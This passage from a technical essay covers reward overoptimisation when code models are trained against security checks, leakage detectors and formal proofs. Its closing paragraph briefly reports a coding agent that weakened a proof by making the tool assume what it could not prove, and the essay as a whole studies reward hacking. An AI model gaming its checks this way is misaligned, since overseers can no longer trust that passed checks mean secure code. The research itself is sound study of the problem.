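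They optimised language models against these proxies in two ways. One was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n, and the other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α / (2β), and at twice that distance the benefit is gone. For reinforcement learning, β is multiplied by log d instead of d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

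Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They compare this to a proxy that ignores a relevant feature. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting for a high proxy score still improves the true quality, though only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

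A security check with a coverage gap or a model gap also leaves out a relevant feature, since the flaw does not affect its result. But a pass-or-fail check has a maximum score. Once nearly every program passes, the check stops influencing the model, and further changes come from the rest of the reward, such as the unit tests.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward ends up reducing the true reward. They generated many small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square, and gave each one a true reward and several proxies. As they optimised a proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate for code models, but the experiments show that proxy failure is not inevitable.

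Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each way an agent could behave corresponds to a point in a many-sided shape, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards the proxy improves both at first. At the edge of the shape, the agent can't keep going in the same direction and has to move along a face instead, which may lower the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping before that happens, but stopping early can mean missing some improvement in the true reward.

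Overoptimisation can occur without a separate proxy model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a proxy can support. In their analysis, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

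√min(K, log M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Once K is larger than about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from a proxy built on a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the formula well. The result applies most directly to a learned check such as SecCodePRM, since a fixed set of rules or tests has no equivalent of M.

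### Where the two cases differ

Library developers seldom write code to satisfy a leakage detector. Most respondents to the 2022 survey did not routinely run one. When Wichelmann and Pätschke reported leaks in several JavaScript libraries, only one author replied. He acknowledged the leaks but said the package was no longer maintained and fixing them would require major changes. A detector with so little influence on the code can hardly cause overoptimisation. The leaks in released libraries are therefore evidence of how often flaws go unnoticed, but provide little evidence of what happens when a detector's verdict determines what code gets written.

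Ordinary development is more like training when a developer keeps changing a program until the detector reports nothing. Microwalk-CI can encourage this because developers can run it on every proposed change. Even then, developers usually want the code to be secure and may know about leaks the detector misses, while training responds only to the reward.

A clean result also tends to mean more for a cipher than for most other software, because random inputs reach most of a cipher's code. A probe that tries to make a program return a forbidden file, for example, tests only one file name in one situation. Leakage detectors also check for violations of one precise rule, while a general security check has to detect many unrelated kinds of flaw. The record of leakage detectors may therefore make general security checks look more reliable than they are.

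Third, in the evidence from AI-written code, a security signal and a held-out test can disagree for several reasons. REAL relies on rules that cover only some weaknesses. A model that judges source code can misjudge it. FALCON is the most like a dynamic leakage detector, because many of its misses probably come from inputs it never tries. It also produced the best results in both repair and training. So the clearest signs of overoptimisation come from the checks that least resemble leakage detectors.

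The model-written tests in Le and colleagues' repair experiment are an intermediate case, since they run the program but can specify the wrong output. Over five rounds, the number of programs that passed the held-out tests went from 73 to 75, 77, 73 and finally 71, although more programs passed the model-written tests at the end than at the start. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, but the changes here are small enough to be chance.

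The experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest to isolating the effect of a coverage gap, and the weaker tests did almost no harm. But the experiment had no separate functional reward that could favour the programs those tests wrongly accepted.

### Uncertain verdicts, fresh tests and combined checks

One response to missed flaws is to report a pass separately from a lack of evidence, as CT-KAT and FALCON do. This helps readers, but FALCON's training reward gives both results full credit.

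The extra verdict would also rarely apply. In FALCON's tests with coding agents, 11.39% of the probes failed the faithfulness check. If those failures were independent, all five probes for a function would fail in about two of every 100,000 cases. The failures are probably related, so the true figure should be higher. Still, most missed flaws are likely to be in programs whose probes ran normally and found nothing.

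Fresh tests address this more common problem. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers replaced the proxy during reinforcement learning with one trained on new data. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the training into k equal stages with a new proxy for each raises the final gold score by

β · d · log k.

Under the formula, going from one stage to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. The formula is expected to break down when the stages become very short. New proxies would not remove the loss from random noise.

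In the selection example, fresh tests would have to catch a quarter of the remaining leaks in every round to stop the leaky share from growing, because 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. New inputs might catch that many of the leaks on uncommon paths, but they would not catch a leak outside the detector's model, such as KyberSlash. Le and colleagues leave it to future work to regenerate FALCON's probes during training.

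Combining checks works best if they miss different flaws. Suppose a second detector also misses a quarter of the leaks, independently of the first, and the developer rejects any program that either one flags. Together they miss 6.25% of the leaks, and the leaky share after filtering falls from 9.7% to 2.6%. If both miss the same leaks, the second detector catches no additional ones. Le and colleagues did not measure how often REAL, SecCodePRM and FALCON missed the same flaws, so overlap is only a possible explanation for their results with combined rewards.

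### Proofs that cover every input

A sound proof leaves no coverage gap for the property it proves, and with AI such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and in some cases patched them before completing the proof. For comparison, Anthropic notes that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

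The proofs build on existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated inputs to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They hold for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An input close to that limit has more than 500 million bits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

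If a check of this kind replaced the detector in the selection example, it would reject every program with the kind of flaw that its proofs rule out, so no such program could be selected for doing well on the functional tests. But the proofs do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the fuzz tests never call.

A build gap also remains for most users, whose computers do not have RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports progress on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. Two companies produced a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library built into it. Because the proof concerns the compiled program, it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

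The property that Claude proved doesn't cover side channels. The early-exit password check never crashes, so it could pass this kind of proof and still reveal the password. Ruling out such leaks requires a separate proof, from a tool such as SCOUT-CT.

A correct proof can also leave out software that the program depends on. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the supporting software of Lean, the language used for the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but Keles (2026) makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic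 about the technology but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

Rewarding a model for proofs would raise a different problem. A sound tool may fail to prove that a secure program is secure, as probably happened with many of the functions that CT-LLVM examined. A model trained to produce provable code might learn to write simpler programs, which could be an advantage, or to avoid useful features that are hard to verify. It might also weaken the proof itself, as Philipp's coding agent did when it made the proof tool assume what it could not prove.
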